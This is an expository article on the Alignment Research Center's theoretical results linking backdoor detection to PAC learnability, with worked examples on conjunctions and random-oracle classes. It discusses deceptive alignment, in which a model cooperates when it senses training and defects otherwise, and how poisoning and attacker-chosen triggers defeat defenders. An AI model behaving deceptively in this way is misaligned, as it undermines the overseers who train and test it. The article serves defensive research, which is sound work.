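# Backdoor defendability and PAC learnability: the Alignment Research Center's implication and separation results

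## The detection game and the definition of learning

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a modification that changes the model's behavior on certain inputs, called triggers, and leaves it almost unchanged on all others. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, then an efficient algorithm can also detect the triggers of backdoors in that class. The converse fails, at least in some settings, because some classes are easy to defend although no efficient algorithm can learn them. The known examples either give every program access to one shared random function or use functions that may have no fast program.

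*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves both results. The researchers, working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, California, studied backdoors as an imperfect model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when subtle cues suggest it is in training and uncooperatively when those cues are missing.

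Their defender works at runtime. It receives a model and one input, and must either flag the input or let it through. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on the work, Hilton (2024) contrasts this with the more usual task of deciding whether a model contains a backdoor by inspecting the model alone. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 how to plant a backdoor that no efficient defender can detect in that setting, even with full access to the model, unless it can break standard encryption. A runtime defender has more information because it also sees a particular input.

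### Functions and their descriptions

The game concerns functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests thinking of this as reading a model's output one bit at a time. A representation class F is a set of such functions together with a scheme for describing each one as a string of bits. The scheme matters because the defender reads the description, and two descriptions of the same function can reveal different amounts. When computing time matters, the length of a description may grow only polynomially in n.

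Conjunctions of literals are a convenient small class. A literal is a variable such as x₁ or its negation ¬x₁, and a conjunction returns 1 when all of its literals are true. For example, x₁ ∧ ¬x₄ returns 1 exactly when the first input bit is 1 and the fourth is 0. Two bits per variable are enough to describe any conjunction, one for whether the variable appears plain and one for whether it appears negated. With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 inputs and about 3.5 billion conjunctions, a tiny share of all functions on 20 bits.

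### The moves

Definition 3.1 of the paper sets out the game as follows.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's algorithm, chooses a probability distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f*, also from F.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f* with the trigger x*. Call the pair that arrives (f', x').
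5. The defender answers "accept" or "reject".

"Accept" is the right answer for the original function and "reject" for the backdoored one. The attacker's choice in the third move must also be ε-valid, which means that f* almost always agrees with f but disagrees with it on the trigger:

Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

If the attacker breaks either condition and the coin selects f*, the defender wins whatever it answers. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some algorithm, the detection strategy, wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. This includes the worst case over all choices of D, f and f*, however much computing time it takes to find them. Guessing at random wins half the time, so only δ below one half is of interest.

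The defender receives six things:

- the description of f'
- the input x'
- the value f'(x')
- access to an example oracle, Ex(f', D), which on each call returns a fresh input x from D together with its label f'(x)
- the number ε
- the number δ

The oracle's labels come from f', so a defender holding the backdoored function gets backdoored labels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, list this among the differences from their own model of defense, where some constructions use correctly labeled samples. If f' is quickly computable, the defender could compute the labels itself, but it would still need the oracle for the inputs because it has no other access to D.

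In one play of the game with conjunctions on 20 bits, the attacker chooses the uniform distribution as D and f = x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ … ∧ x₁₀, which returns 1 on 1,024 of the 1,048,576 inputs. The random trigger x* is almost certainly one of the other inputs, in which case f(x*) = 0 and the attacker needs a conjunction f* that returns 1 at x*. One choice is the conjunction of all twenty literals that are true at x*, which returns 1 only there. This f* disagrees with f on 1,025 inputs, the trigger and the 1,024 where f returns 1. That is a fraction of about 0.00098, so f* is valid for ε = 0.001.

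With ε = 0.0001, the same attacker has no valid reply, whatever conjunction it chooses as f*. When f(x*) = 0, the trigger makes some literal of f false, and f* cannot contain that literal if it is to return 1 at x*. Flipping the corresponding bit therefore turns any input on which both functions return 1 into one on which only f* does. So f* gains at least as many inputs as it keeps from the 1,024 on which f returns 1, and the two functions disagree on at least 1,024 inputs. The rare triggers with f(x*) = 1 don't help the attacker either, because any conjunction that returns 0 at such a point also returns 0 on at least half of the 1,024. To have a valid reply to most triggers under the uniform distribution, the attacker would have to start from a conjunction of at least fourteen literals, which would rarely return 1.

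### Why the trigger comes between the two functions

The order of the first three moves gives the defender a chance of winning. As the Alignment Research Center explains, if the attacker could choose the trigger, the attacker would pick two functions that agree on most inputs and choose a point where they differ. In general the defender could then do no better than random guessing, since nothing would mark one of the two functions as the original. Drawing the trigger at random breaks that symmetry, because the attacker then needs a way of inserting backdoors that works for a typical input.

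The trigger must be random, and the attacker must also commit to f before seeing the trigger. Christiano and colleagues show why the second condition is needed, using the class of functions that return 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. Each of these functions is a conjunction of n literals, so the class is contained in the running example. Let 1ₐ be the function that returns 1 only at the point a, and let D be uniform.

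Suppose the attacker may choose both functions after x* is drawn. It lets f be the function that returns 1 only at x*, picks a second random point b, and sets f* = 1_b. (If b happens to equal x*, the attacker keeps f* and moves the special point of f elsewhere.) The two functions disagree at two points out of 2ⁿ, so f* is valid for any ε of at least 2/2ⁿ. Whichever function the coin selects, the defender sees a function with one random special point and an unrelated random input. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no defender can win more than half the time, even with unlimited computation. The attack works because the unusual value at x* is in the original function f, and f* removes it.

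In the actual game, the attacker commits to f = 1ₐ before x* is drawn, so x* almost certainly differs from a. Since f(x*) = 0, the backdoored function must return 1 at x*, and only one function in the class does. The defender can therefore reject whenever f'(x') = 1. Under the uniform distribution, this rule raises a false alarm only if the fresh input is a, and it misses a backdoor only if the trigger is a. The defender's total chance of losing is 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a million for n = 20, compared with about one half when x* is drawn before the attacker chooses f.

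Goldwasser and colleagues describe an "inversion" between ARC's game and their own. In ARC's game, the attacker controls the distribution and the true function, and the input is random, whereas in theirs the distribution comes from nature and the attacker picks the input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a study of watermarks and adversarial defenses, draws nearly the same contrast with its own setting and concludes that the definitions are not directly comparable. ARC's attacker is also stronger than one who can only tamper with training data, since such an attacker never chooses the function directly, as Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. ARC defends letting the attacker choose f and D as a worst-case assumption, and the random trigger is the only part of the game designed to favor the defender.

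### Learning, and the two meanings of a small error

How hard a class is to learn depends partly on how many patterns of labels its functions can produce. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The single-point functions have VC dimension 1, because none of them returns 1 on more than one input.

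For n ≥ 2, conjunctions on n bits have VC dimension n. The dimension is at least n because conjunctions shatter the n inputs that contain exactly one 0. Among these inputs, the literal xᵢ is false only on the one whose zero is in position i, so joining the right literals gives any chosen subset the label 0 and the rest the label 1. Natschläger and Schmitt prove in *Exact VC-Dimension of Boolean Monomials* that the dimension is at most n. If conjunctions shattered n + 1 inputs, then for each input some conjunction would be false on that input alone, so it would contain a literal that is false on that input and true on the others. There would be n + 1 such literals over n variables, so two of them would share a variable. If they were the same literal, it would be false on two of the inputs, and if they were opposites, one of them would be false on any third input. Either case is a contradiction,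 because each literal is false on only one of the inputs.

VC dimension does not account for computing time. The standard definition of learning that does is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner knows the class F but not the target function f or the distribution D. It draws labeled examples from Ex(f, D) and outputs a hypothesis h. The probability that h disagrees with f on more than a chosen fraction of inputs, the error parameter, must be at most a second chosen number, the confidence parameter. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if one algorithm achieves this for every f in F and every D, in time polynomial in n and in the inverses of the two parameters.

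*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains what this definition requires and allows. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it must hold for any D, though accuracy is measured on the same D that supplied the examples. The setting is realizable, meaning that some function in F fits the labels perfectly. The hypothesis h need not belong to F, so a learner for conjunctions may output another kind of formula or program, as long as it is quick to evaluate.

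The elimination algorithm, as Servedio calls it, learns conjunctions efficiently. It starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, which contradicts itself and so always returns 0. For each example with label 1, it deletes every literal that is false on that example, since the target cannot contain it. On four bits, the positive example 1100 removes ¬x₁, ¬x₂, x₃ and x₄. The algorithm never deletes a literal that belongs to the target, so its hypothesis can err only by returning 0 where the target returns 1. A general bound for algorithms that fit their sample perfectly puts the number of examples needed at the logarithm of the number of hypotheses plus the logarithm of one over the confidence parameter, all divided by the error parameter. For 20 bits, with both parameters at 0.01, this is about 2,700 examples.

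Definition 5.1 similarly limits the defender's time. A class is efficiently defendable if there is a fixed polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every positive ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), a detection strategy running in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with probability at least 1 − δ. A proof that a class is efficiently defendable can use any polynomial p, however large. Some upper bound on ε is necessary because, outside trivial cases, even a defender with unlimited time needs ε to be small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension.

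In the game, ε restricts the attacker, so making it smaller helps the defender, whereas making the learner's error parameter smaller makes learning harder. In the conjunction example, tightening the error parameter from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the bound from about 26,600 examples to about 266,000. The same change to ε left the attacker who began with ten literals with no valid backdoor. A definition that promises success only for small ε is therefore easier for the defender to meet, while a learner that succeeded only for large errors would hardly count as a learner. The closer counterpart of the learner's error parameter is δ. The defender's input is random in both cases, so if a detection strategy misjudges a small fraction of inputs, that fraction counts toward δ, along with the chance of unlucky samples.

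## Turning a learning algorithm into a backdoor detector

If the defender knew f(x'), the original function's value on the given input, it would hardly ever lose. It would compare f(x') with f'(x'), the value of the function it was given. These agree when the coin selects the original function and differ when it selects a valid backdoored one. The defender does not have f, but f' agrees with f almost everywhere, so nearly all the labels from its example oracle match f. A learning algorithm can use these labels to predict f(x'), but the prediction may be wrong if a few of them come from the backdoor.

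### How small ε has to be

Theorem 4.1 of Christiano and colleagues determines, up to a constant factor, how well a defender with unlimited computing time can do. For a class of VC dimension d, the best possible confidence is max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)), where Θ(dε) is a quantity between two fixed multiples of dε. The proof shows that some detection strategy loses with probability at most 15dε, and that against every strategy some attacker wins with probability at least (d − 1)ε/2, until the defender can do no better than guess.

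The attack behind the second bound uses a set of inputs that the class shatters. For conjunctions on 20 variables, one such set is the 20 inputs that contain exactly one 0, where uᵢ has its 0 in position i. The attacker gives each of u₁ to u₁₉ probability ε and gives u₂₀ the rest. It chooses f to be the conjunction of x₂₀ with a random subset of x₁ to x₁₉. If the trigger is uᵢ for some i below 20, the attacker forms f* by adding the literal xᵢ to f, or removing it if it is already there. Among the inputs that can occur, f* differs from f only on uᵢ, so f* is valid.

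Adding or removing one literal turns a random subset into another random subset, so on these 19 inputs the defender sees the same distribution whether or not there is a backdoor, and it can only guess. It loses half of the time that one of them comes up, which is 9.5ε in total. For a confidence of 0.9, then, no defender can cope with ε above 1/95. At ε = 1/19 the 19 inputs use up all the probability and every play is a coin flip. (The attacker's random choice of f is harmless to the argument, because a guarantee that holds for every f also holds on average.)

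The defense in Theorem 4.1 comes from work on poisoned training data. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) considered an adversary who knows which test input the learner will face and may replace a fraction η of its N training examples. Their learner cuts the sample into about 7ηN blocks, trains a separate hypothesis on each and takes a majority vote. The adversary can replace only ηN examples, so it can corrupt only about a seventh of the blocks. The blocks must be long enough to produce good hypotheses but short enough that there are enough of them to outvote the corrupted ones. The learner's error is at most a constant times dη, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that no learner can do better than a smaller constant times dη.

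In the backdoor game, the defender can call the oracle as often as it likes, so it doesn't have to divide up a fixed sample, and ε replaces η. For each vote, Christiano and colleagues use a prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, whose error after m − 1 examples is at most d/m. That method takes exponential time. In Corollary 5.2, they replace it with an efficient PAC learner to show that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable.

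### The procedure

To win with probability at least 1 − δ, the defender proceeds as follows.

1. Let m − 1 be the number of examples the learner needs when its error parameter and its confidence parameter are both δ/12. Let r be the smallest whole number above 200 ln(1/δ).
2. Draw m − 1 examples from the oracle, which labels them with f'.
3. Run the learner on these examples to get a hypothesis h.
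4. Record h(x') as one vote.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh examples until there are r votes.
6. Reject if more than half of the votes differ from f'(x'), and accept otherwise.

The guarantee covers every ε up to 1/(5(m − 1)). The definition of efficient defendability allows this bound because m is polynomial in n and 1/δ. The published proof instead sets m just above 1/(5ε). Read literally, this means the defender would have to draw exponentially many examples when ε is as small as 2⁻ⁿ. Choosing m based on how many examples the learner needs avoids this problem without changing the rest of the argument.

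### The proof

If the examples for one vote are all labeled according to f, then with probability at least 1 − δ/12 the learner produces a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a δ/12 fraction of inputs. The vote on a random input is therefore wrong with probability at most δ/12 + δ/12 = δ/6, averaged over both the examples and the input.

Suppose first that the coin selects the original function and a fresh input x. On average, at most a fraction δ/6 of the votes are wrong. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. The probability that more than half the votes are wrong is therefore at most δ/3, which bounds the chance of a false alarm.

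Now suppose the coin selects f* and the trigger. We may assume f* is ε-valid, because otherwise the defender wins. A vote is contaminated if its sample includes an input on which f and f* differ. Its clean prediction is the one the learner would have made from the same inputs labeled by f. An uncontaminated vote equals its clean prediction. So if at least half of the votes are wrong about f(x*), then either at least a quarter of all votes are contaminated or at least a quarter of the clean predictions are wrong.

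For each of the m − 1 inputs in a sample, the probability that f and f* differ on it is at most ε, so a vote is contaminated with probability at most (m − 1)ε ≤ 1/5. The samples are independent, so we can apply Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded random variables is far from its expected value. The probability that at least a quarter of the votes are contaminated is therefore at most exp(−2(1/4 − 1/5)²r) = exp(−r/200), which is less than δ by the choice of r.

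The bound on the clean predictions requires the trigger x* to be random, because a PAC learner's error is guaranteed to be small only on average over D, not on any particular input. That average applies to x* because the attacker fixed f before x* was drawn from D, as a test input would be. The attacker chose f* after seeing x*, but the clean predictions don't involve f*. So each is wrong with probability at most δ/6, and by Markov's inequality a quarter or more of them are wrong with probability at most 2δ/3.

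The coin makes each case equally likely, so the defender loses with probability at most

½ · δ/3 + ½ · (2δ/3 + exp(−r/200)) < δ/2 + δ/2 = δ.

The running time is r times that of one vote, which is polynomial in n and 1/δ. This completes the proof. Replacing δ/6 with d/m in the same sum gives a loss of 3d/m plus a term that vanishes as r grows. Setting m just above 1/(5ε) turns 3d/m into the 15dε of Theorem 4.1.

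Voting reduces the error from contamination but not the error from the learner's mistakes. All r votes concern the same input x', so if the learner tends to get x' wrong, the votes will tend to be wrong together, and a larger r does not help. The proof therefore uses Markov's inequality for the learner's mistakes and can use the much stronger Hoeffding bound only for contamination.

The corollary does not need voting. With a single vote, the defender loses with probability at most δ/6 + (m − 1)ε/2, which is below δ whenever ε is at most δ/(m − 1), and this bound on ε is also an inverse polynomial. Voting matters for Theorem 4.1, where the aim is to tolerate the largest possible ε. With a single vote, the best choice of m gives a losing probability of about √(2dε), which is far worse than 15dε when dε is very small.

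### Conjunctions on 20 variables

If δ = 0.1, both of the learner's parameters are 1/120. There are 3²⁰ conjunctions on 20 variables, so by Servedio's bound for finite classes, the learner needs 120 × (20 ln 3 + ln 120) examples, or 3,212 after rounding up. The procedure then works for ε up to 1/16,060. It takes 461 votes, since 200 ln 10 is about 460.5. In total, it uses 461 × 3,212, or about 1.48 million, examples.

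That is more than the 1,048,576 possible inputs on 20 bits, so at this size the method saves nothing over trying every input. On 200 variables, the same calculation gives about 12.4 million examples, far fewer than the 2²⁰⁰ possible inputs. In the 20-variable case, a defender who knows that ε is below 1/32,120 could skip the voting and use a single sample of 3,212 examples.

Let D be uniform, let f return 1 only at the all-ones input, and let f* return 1 only at the trigger x*. Then f and f* differ on two of the 1,048,576 inputs, well within the limit. The elimination algorithm keeps its initial all-0 hypothesis until it receives an example with label 1.

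If the defender has f* and x*, the only such example is x* itself, which appears in a given sample of 3,212 with probability of about 0.3 percent. When a sample contains x*, the resulting hypothesis returns 1 on x*, which is a wrong vote. This happens to 1.4 of the 461 votes on average. Every other sample leaves the hypothesis at 0, so its vote on x* is 0. About 459 or 460 votes therefore differ from f*(x*) = 1, and the defender rejects. A sample may also contain the all-ones input, which f* labels 0 and f would label 1. That vote is contaminated by the definition above, but its prediction on x* is still 0, so the proof counts more spoiled votes here than there are wrong ones.

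If the defender holds f and a fresh input x, then in almost every play f(x) = 0 and every vote is 0, so the defender accepts. The exception is x = (1, …, 1), which has about a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn. In that case f(x) = 1 but nearly all the votes are 0, so the defender raises a false alarm.

### Where the guarantee stops

A larger ε can contaminate more of the samples. If f and f* disagree on one input in a thousand, up to 96 percent of samples of size 3,212 contain at least one backdoored label, and a majority vote is not guaranteed to be correct when most of the votes come from contaminated samples. Smaller samples would be contaminated less often but would give the learner less information. For conjunctions on 20 variables and confidence 0.9, the efficient procedure is proven to work up to ε = 1/16,060 and the exponential-time version up to 1/3,000, while the shattered-set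 attack defeats every defender above 1/95. Neither half of Theorem 4.1 covers values between 1/3,000 and 1/95.

An attacker who picks the trigger can aim at the learner's mistakes. In the single-point attack described earlier, f returns 1 only at the trigger and f* only at some other random point. The learner errs on about one input in a million, and the attacker has chosen that input as the trigger. Nearly every vote is 0 and f*(x*) is also 0, so the defender accepts the backdoor. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* studies a related setting in which the attacker does choose the inputs. There, for some learning tasks, an attacker can use cryptography to generate inputs that no efficient defender can tell from ordinary draws, and on which every such defender often errs.

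The learner must also work for every D, because the attacker chooses D. Many algorithms in Servedio's survey succeed only under the uniform distribution or another fixed one, so using one of them in the procedure gives a defense for that distribution alone. Some learners that make membership queries can also be used, since the defender can run f' on inputs of its choice.

The game requires the backdoored function f* to belong to F, but the proof never uses this because it assumes every contaminated vote is wrong. The defender also never reads the description of f'.

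### The objection from deceptive alignment

In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a model that cooperates everywhere, f* is a deceptively aligned model, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating. The procedure then amounts to training several new models on the suspect model's outputs and flagging an input when most of the new models disagree with the suspect model. ARC calls this "distillation plus ensembling". ARC also argues that it is fair to assume a small ε. If ε were large compared with 1/d, f and f* would disagree often enough during training that the deceptive behavior would be trained away, at least if the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

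ARC nevertheless doubts that the method would catch a deceptive model, for two reasons. The new models come from similar training, so whatever made the first model deceptive may make them deceptive too. The theorem, though correct, also relies mainly on the trigger being random, and there is no random trigger in deceptive alignment, the case that motivated it. A deceptive model's own reasoning determines when it defects. If one model takes an input as a sign that training is over, the new models might do the same, and voting cannot correct an error they all share.

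Christiano and colleagues see more promise in other ways of smoothing out a function's oddities. They analyze one in Appendix A that involves no relearning. The defender draws a single function h from F at random, with probability proportional to P(h) · exp(−β|h − f'|). P is a prior distribution over F, |h − f'| is the fraction of inputs on which h and f' disagree, and β controls how tightly the draws cluster around f'. The defender accepts if h(x') = f'(x') and rejects otherwise.

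Replacing f with the backdoored function f* multiplies the probability of drawing any given h by at most exp(2βε), which is about 7.4 when β = 1/ε. Draws centered on f* are therefore wrong at the trigger at most about 7.4 times as often as draws centered on f. With a suitable prior, the defender's chance of losing is at most a constant times dε log(1/(dε)), which is slightly worse than the bound for voting.

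The hope is that an approximation could start from the given model's parameters, for instance by sampling small random changes to them, instead of training from scratch. Because the draws are insensitive to small changes in f, they might even expose odd behavior already in f. But this is only a hope about approximations, and the proof again averages over a random x*, so it addresses only the first of ARC's two worries. ARC's post is more pessimistic than the appendix. It suggests that many regularizers might favor deceptive alignment if strategies that reason about consequences are deeper and more general than the alternatives. Mechanistic defenses, which examine how a function computes its output, would at least not depend on relearning.

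### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

Corollary 5.2 assumes that the class is learnable. Kaneko argues that for one common kind of backdoor, this assumption holds automatically. The attacker has a rule V that marks some inputs as triggers, and installs it by training a model on examples that V has labeled. Training the model and then checking whether the backdoor fires on a new input is a way of learning V. So if the attack works on new triggers, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and get an equally accurate copy of V. It follows that poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

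The argument needs several assumptions.

- V influences the training only through the labels. The architecture, the starting weights and the randomness must be independent of it.
- The training inputs come independently from the same distribution on which the attacker later uses the backdoor.
- The training procedure is public apart from V, and the defender can see the whole model, which computes V without outside help.
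- The defender has its own independent sample from that distribution, with labels that correctly mark which inputs are triggers.

In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko trained attackers and defenders on equal numbers of examples. One rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position of a 16-number sequence was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models applied this rule to new inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. On a second rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, attackers and defenders both stayed near 50 percent on new inputs, although the attackers' models scored 82 to 87 percent on their training examples.

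The last assumption matters most. A defender in ARC's game never receives a list of known triggers, and such a list would be empty if only one of the 2ⁿ inputs were a trigger. Kaneko also tested defenders that had to find likely triggers by searching the backdoored model. When a trigger consisted of one or two strings, these defenders needed no more examples than defenders with correct labels. When a trigger required ten strings to appear together, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

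## Classes that can be defended but not learned efficiently

If the functions in a class all differ greatly from one another, the attacker has no valid backdoor to insert, and the defender can win without predicting anything. Such classes can also be very hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues use this idea in Theorem 5.3 to show that, in the random oracle model, some class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable, so the converse of Corollary 5.2 fails in that model.

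The random oracle model gives every program access to the same function, RAND, which takes a string of any length and returns 0 or 1. A fair coin toss fixes the answer for each string once and for all. The class contains one function for each n-bit key K:

f_K(x) = RAND(K‖x),

where K‖x is the key followed by the input. The key serves as the function's description, and anyone who has it can compute f_K(x) with a single call. Different functions never make the same call, so they behave like 2ⁿ independent random functions.

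With n = 20, there are 1,048,576 keys and as many inputs. Two of the functions typically disagree on 524,000 inputs, give or take a thousand. There are about 550 billion pairs of keys, but the probability that at least one of them agrees on more than 51 percent of inputs is below 10⁻⁷⁹. So under the uniform distribution, the attacker has no valid backdoor unless ε is close to one half, and the defender can accept every time.

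### When the attacker knows the oracle

The attacker may also choose a non-uniform distribution D. A defender who always accepts loses only when the coin selects f* and f* is valid. To beat this defender with probability above δ, the attacker therefore needs valid backdoors for a set of triggers with total probability above 2δ under D.

The published proof, which is the same in the conference version, sets aside every input whose probability exceeds ε, because no valid f* can differ from f there. If the remaining inputs have total probability above 2δ, then by Hoeffding's inequality, two given keys produce functions within ε of each other with probability at most exp(2 − δ/ε). There are fewer than 2²ⁿ⁻¹ pairs of keys, so when ε is much smaller than δ/n, probably no pair produces functions that close.

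This argument works for a distribution fixed before the oracle is drawn. But Definition 3.1 lets the attacker choose D after seeing the full class, and therefore the oracle. The attacker can take any two of the functions, give probability ε to one input where they differ, and spread the rest evenly over the inputs where they agree. The two functions then disagree with probability only ε under D, which the published bound was meant to rule out.

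The theorem still holds because one close pair is of little use to the attacker. A valid f* differs from f on at most an ε fraction of inputs, so it can work as the backdoored function for at most that fraction of triggers. The attacker needs more than 2δ/ε different backdoored functions, all close to f under the same D. The following argument, which is not in the paper, shows that no distribution is likely to allow this.

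Suppose that for some D and f, the triggers with a valid f* have total probability above 2δ. Draw N = 3n of these triggers independently according to D, and pick a valid f* for each. For any ordered pair of triggers, the probability that the first falls where the second's f* differs from f is less than ε/(2δ). There are fewer than 9n² ordered pairs, so if ε is at most 2δ/(9n²), the probability that this happens for at least one pair is below one. Some choice of N triggers therefore avoids it for every pair. For that choice, each f* differs from f at its own trigger and agrees with f at all the others.

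A random class is very unlikely to contain such a pattern. There are at most 2^(n+2nN) ways to choose the key of f, the N triggers and the N other keys. For each choice, the pattern dictates whether each of the N functions agrees with f at each of the N triggers. That is N² independent coin tosses, which all come out as required with probability 2^(−N²). With N = 3n, the probability that the pattern occurs anywhere is at most

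2^(n + 6n² − 9n²) = 2^(n − 3n²).

For n = 20 this is 2⁻¹¹⁸⁰. The pattern does not involve D, so the bound holds even if the attacker studies the entire oracle before choosing a distribution. Theorem 5.3 gives a failure probability below 2^(−n^c) for every c. A larger N achieves this for larger c but requires a stricter limit on ε.

The same pattern appears in research on learning from as few labels as possible. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) calls the size of the largest such pattern in a class its star number. One of the paper's theorems implies that, under any distribution, the fraction of triggers with valid backdoors is at most ε times the star number. If the star number is below 3n, it is therefore enough for ε to be at most 2δ/(3n). With n = 20 and δ = 0.1, this raises the limit on ε from 1/18,000 to 1/300.

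For this class, always accepting is also close to the best possible defense. With n = 20, any given set of 16 inputs is shattered with probability above 99 percent. If ε is at most 1/15, the attack from Theorem 4.1 then makes every defender lose with probability at least 7.5ε, while the defender who always accepts loses with probability below 30ε. The single-point functions, by contrast, have VC dimension 1 but star number 2ⁿ − 1, so always accepting would lose about half the time under the uniform distribution. For those functions, the defender has to check whether f'(x') = 1.

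### Why a learner fails

A learner for the random class needs few examples. With n = 20 and both parameters at 1/4, 61 examples are enough under the bound from Servedio's survey, provided the learner has time to try all 2²⁰ keys and output one that fits. The obstacle is the number of keys, which grows exponentially with n.

Christiano and colleagues count hypotheses to prove that the class is hard to learn. A learner that runs for 1.5ⁿ steps, far more than polynomial time, can output fewer than 2^(1.5ⁿ) different hypotheses. Under the uniform distribution, any one of them has error at most 1/4 on a given f_K with probability at most exp(−2ⁿ⁻³). For n = 20, the learner can output at most about 2³³²⁵ hypotheses, each with a probability below 2^(−189,000) of achieving that error, so almost certainly none of them does.

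The count covers only hypotheses that don't call the oracle, RAND. In the random oracle model, hypotheses may call RAND, so the short program that computes RAND(K‖x) is a possible hypothesis, and it has no error. The proof therefore has to show that the learner cannot find a good hypothesis, even though one always exists.

A standard argument from cryptography fills this gap. Choose K at random and let D be uniform. Suppose the learner draws m examples, and that learning a hypothesis and evaluating it on one fresh input takes q calls to RAND in total. Until one of those calls begins with K, the labels are coin tosses unrelated to anything else the learner sees, so they reveal nothing about K. The probability that any of the q calls begins with K is therefore at most q/2ⁿ. If none does, and the fresh input is not among the examples, the prediction is right exactly half the time. Altogether,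 the prediction is right with probability at most

½ + (q + m)/2ⁿ.

A PAC learner whose error and failure probability are both at most 1/4 must predict correctly with probability at least 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. So q + m must be at least 2ⁿ/16, which is 65,536 for n = 20 and about 10⁵⁹ for n = 200.

This bound is an average over oracles, so a learner might do better on some of them. But a learner that works for every key has a fair chance of predicting correctly for many random keys at once. Applying the same argument to n/2 keys at once shows that any given efficient learner succeeds on only an exponentially small fraction of oracles. This result is weaker than the probability stated in Theorem 5.3, but there are only countably many learning algorithms, so with probability 1 none of them works.

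Membership queries would not help the learner, since the values at inputs it chooses are equally random. Therefore, even the stronger learners that a defender could run on f' cannot learn the class efficiently.

### Doing without the oracle

Ordinary computers have no shared random function, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a fixed table of random bits, with one entry for each key and input, can replace it. Almost every table works, so a suitable one exists for each large n. The defender still always accepts. Hypotheses are now ordinary programs without access to the table, so the published counting argument is enough to show that the class is hard to learn.

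The drawback is that the functions may have no fast program, so the class is not necessarily polynomially evaluatable. For n = 20 the table has 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 137 gigabytes, and increasing n by one quadruples its size. The lack of fast programs also makes the separation less interesting than the one in the random oracle model, where a perfect hypothesis exists but the learner can't find it. Here, learning fails because PAC learning requires a quickly computable hypothesis, and most of these functions have none that is even approximately correct.

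Conjecture 5.4 is that if one-way functions exist, some polynomially evaluatable class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. If true, it would remove the need for both the oracle and the table. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom function. This is quick to compute with a secret key, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a truly random function.

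Replacing RAND(K‖x) with a pseudorandom function keeps the class hard to learn, because an efficient learner could distinguish the function from a random one by predicting its values at new inputs. The defense is harder to carry over, because pseudorandomness limits what an efficient observer can find out about a function with a random, secret key, whereas the attacker has unlimited time and picks the keys. As Christiano and colleagues note, two different keys could give very similar functions.

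Any pseudorandom function becomes an example of this if we add a random input z to its key and flip its output at z. The result is still pseudorandom, because an efficient observer would almost never try z. But under the uniform distribution, an attacker who sees the trigger x* can keep the rest of the key and move the flip from z to x*. The new function differs from the original on only two inputs, so a defender who always accepts would lose about half the time. The defender could instead read z from the key and compare it with x', but a less transparent key might hide the flipped input.

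Christiano and colleagues suggest that adapting their proof "might not be too challenging". One way to prove the conjecture would be to find a pseudorandom function whose class has a star number polynomial in n, since the star number argument shows that always accepting would then be enough. Combining a pseudorandom function with a hash function random enough to rule out large patterns might work, as long as the hash doesn't reveal the key. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a disproof.

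### Backdoors that exist but are easy to detect

The random class is a slightly unsatisfying example because the attacker can hardly ever make a valid move, so Christiano and colleagues extend it to a class of "special-cased" functions. The function described by (K, a, y) returns y at input a and f_K(x) at every other input x. The attacker can now respond to any trigger x* by keeping K, replacing a with x*, and setting y to the opposite of f(x*). The new function differs from f only at x* and possibly at a, so under the uniform distribution it is valid for any ε of at least 2/2ⁿ.

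The larger class is still hard to learn, since it contains every f_K. The defender reads the value a from the description and rejects if x' = a. Under the uniform distribution, this causes a false alarm with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

For other distributions the rule needs an exception, which the paper does not mention. The attacker could choose a distribution that assigns probability one half to the input a. Half of all fresh inputs would then equal a, and in those cases the defender would wrongly reject the original function. But the trigger of a valid backdoor never has probability above ε, so the defender can draw some examples from the oracle and accept if x' is among them. With ten examples, the probability of a false alarm is at most 3.5 percent, whatever the probability of a. If ε = 0.001, the probability that a real trigger appears among the ten is at most 1 percent. Drawing more examples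 reduces false alarms, and a smaller ε keeps the risk of missing a trigger low.

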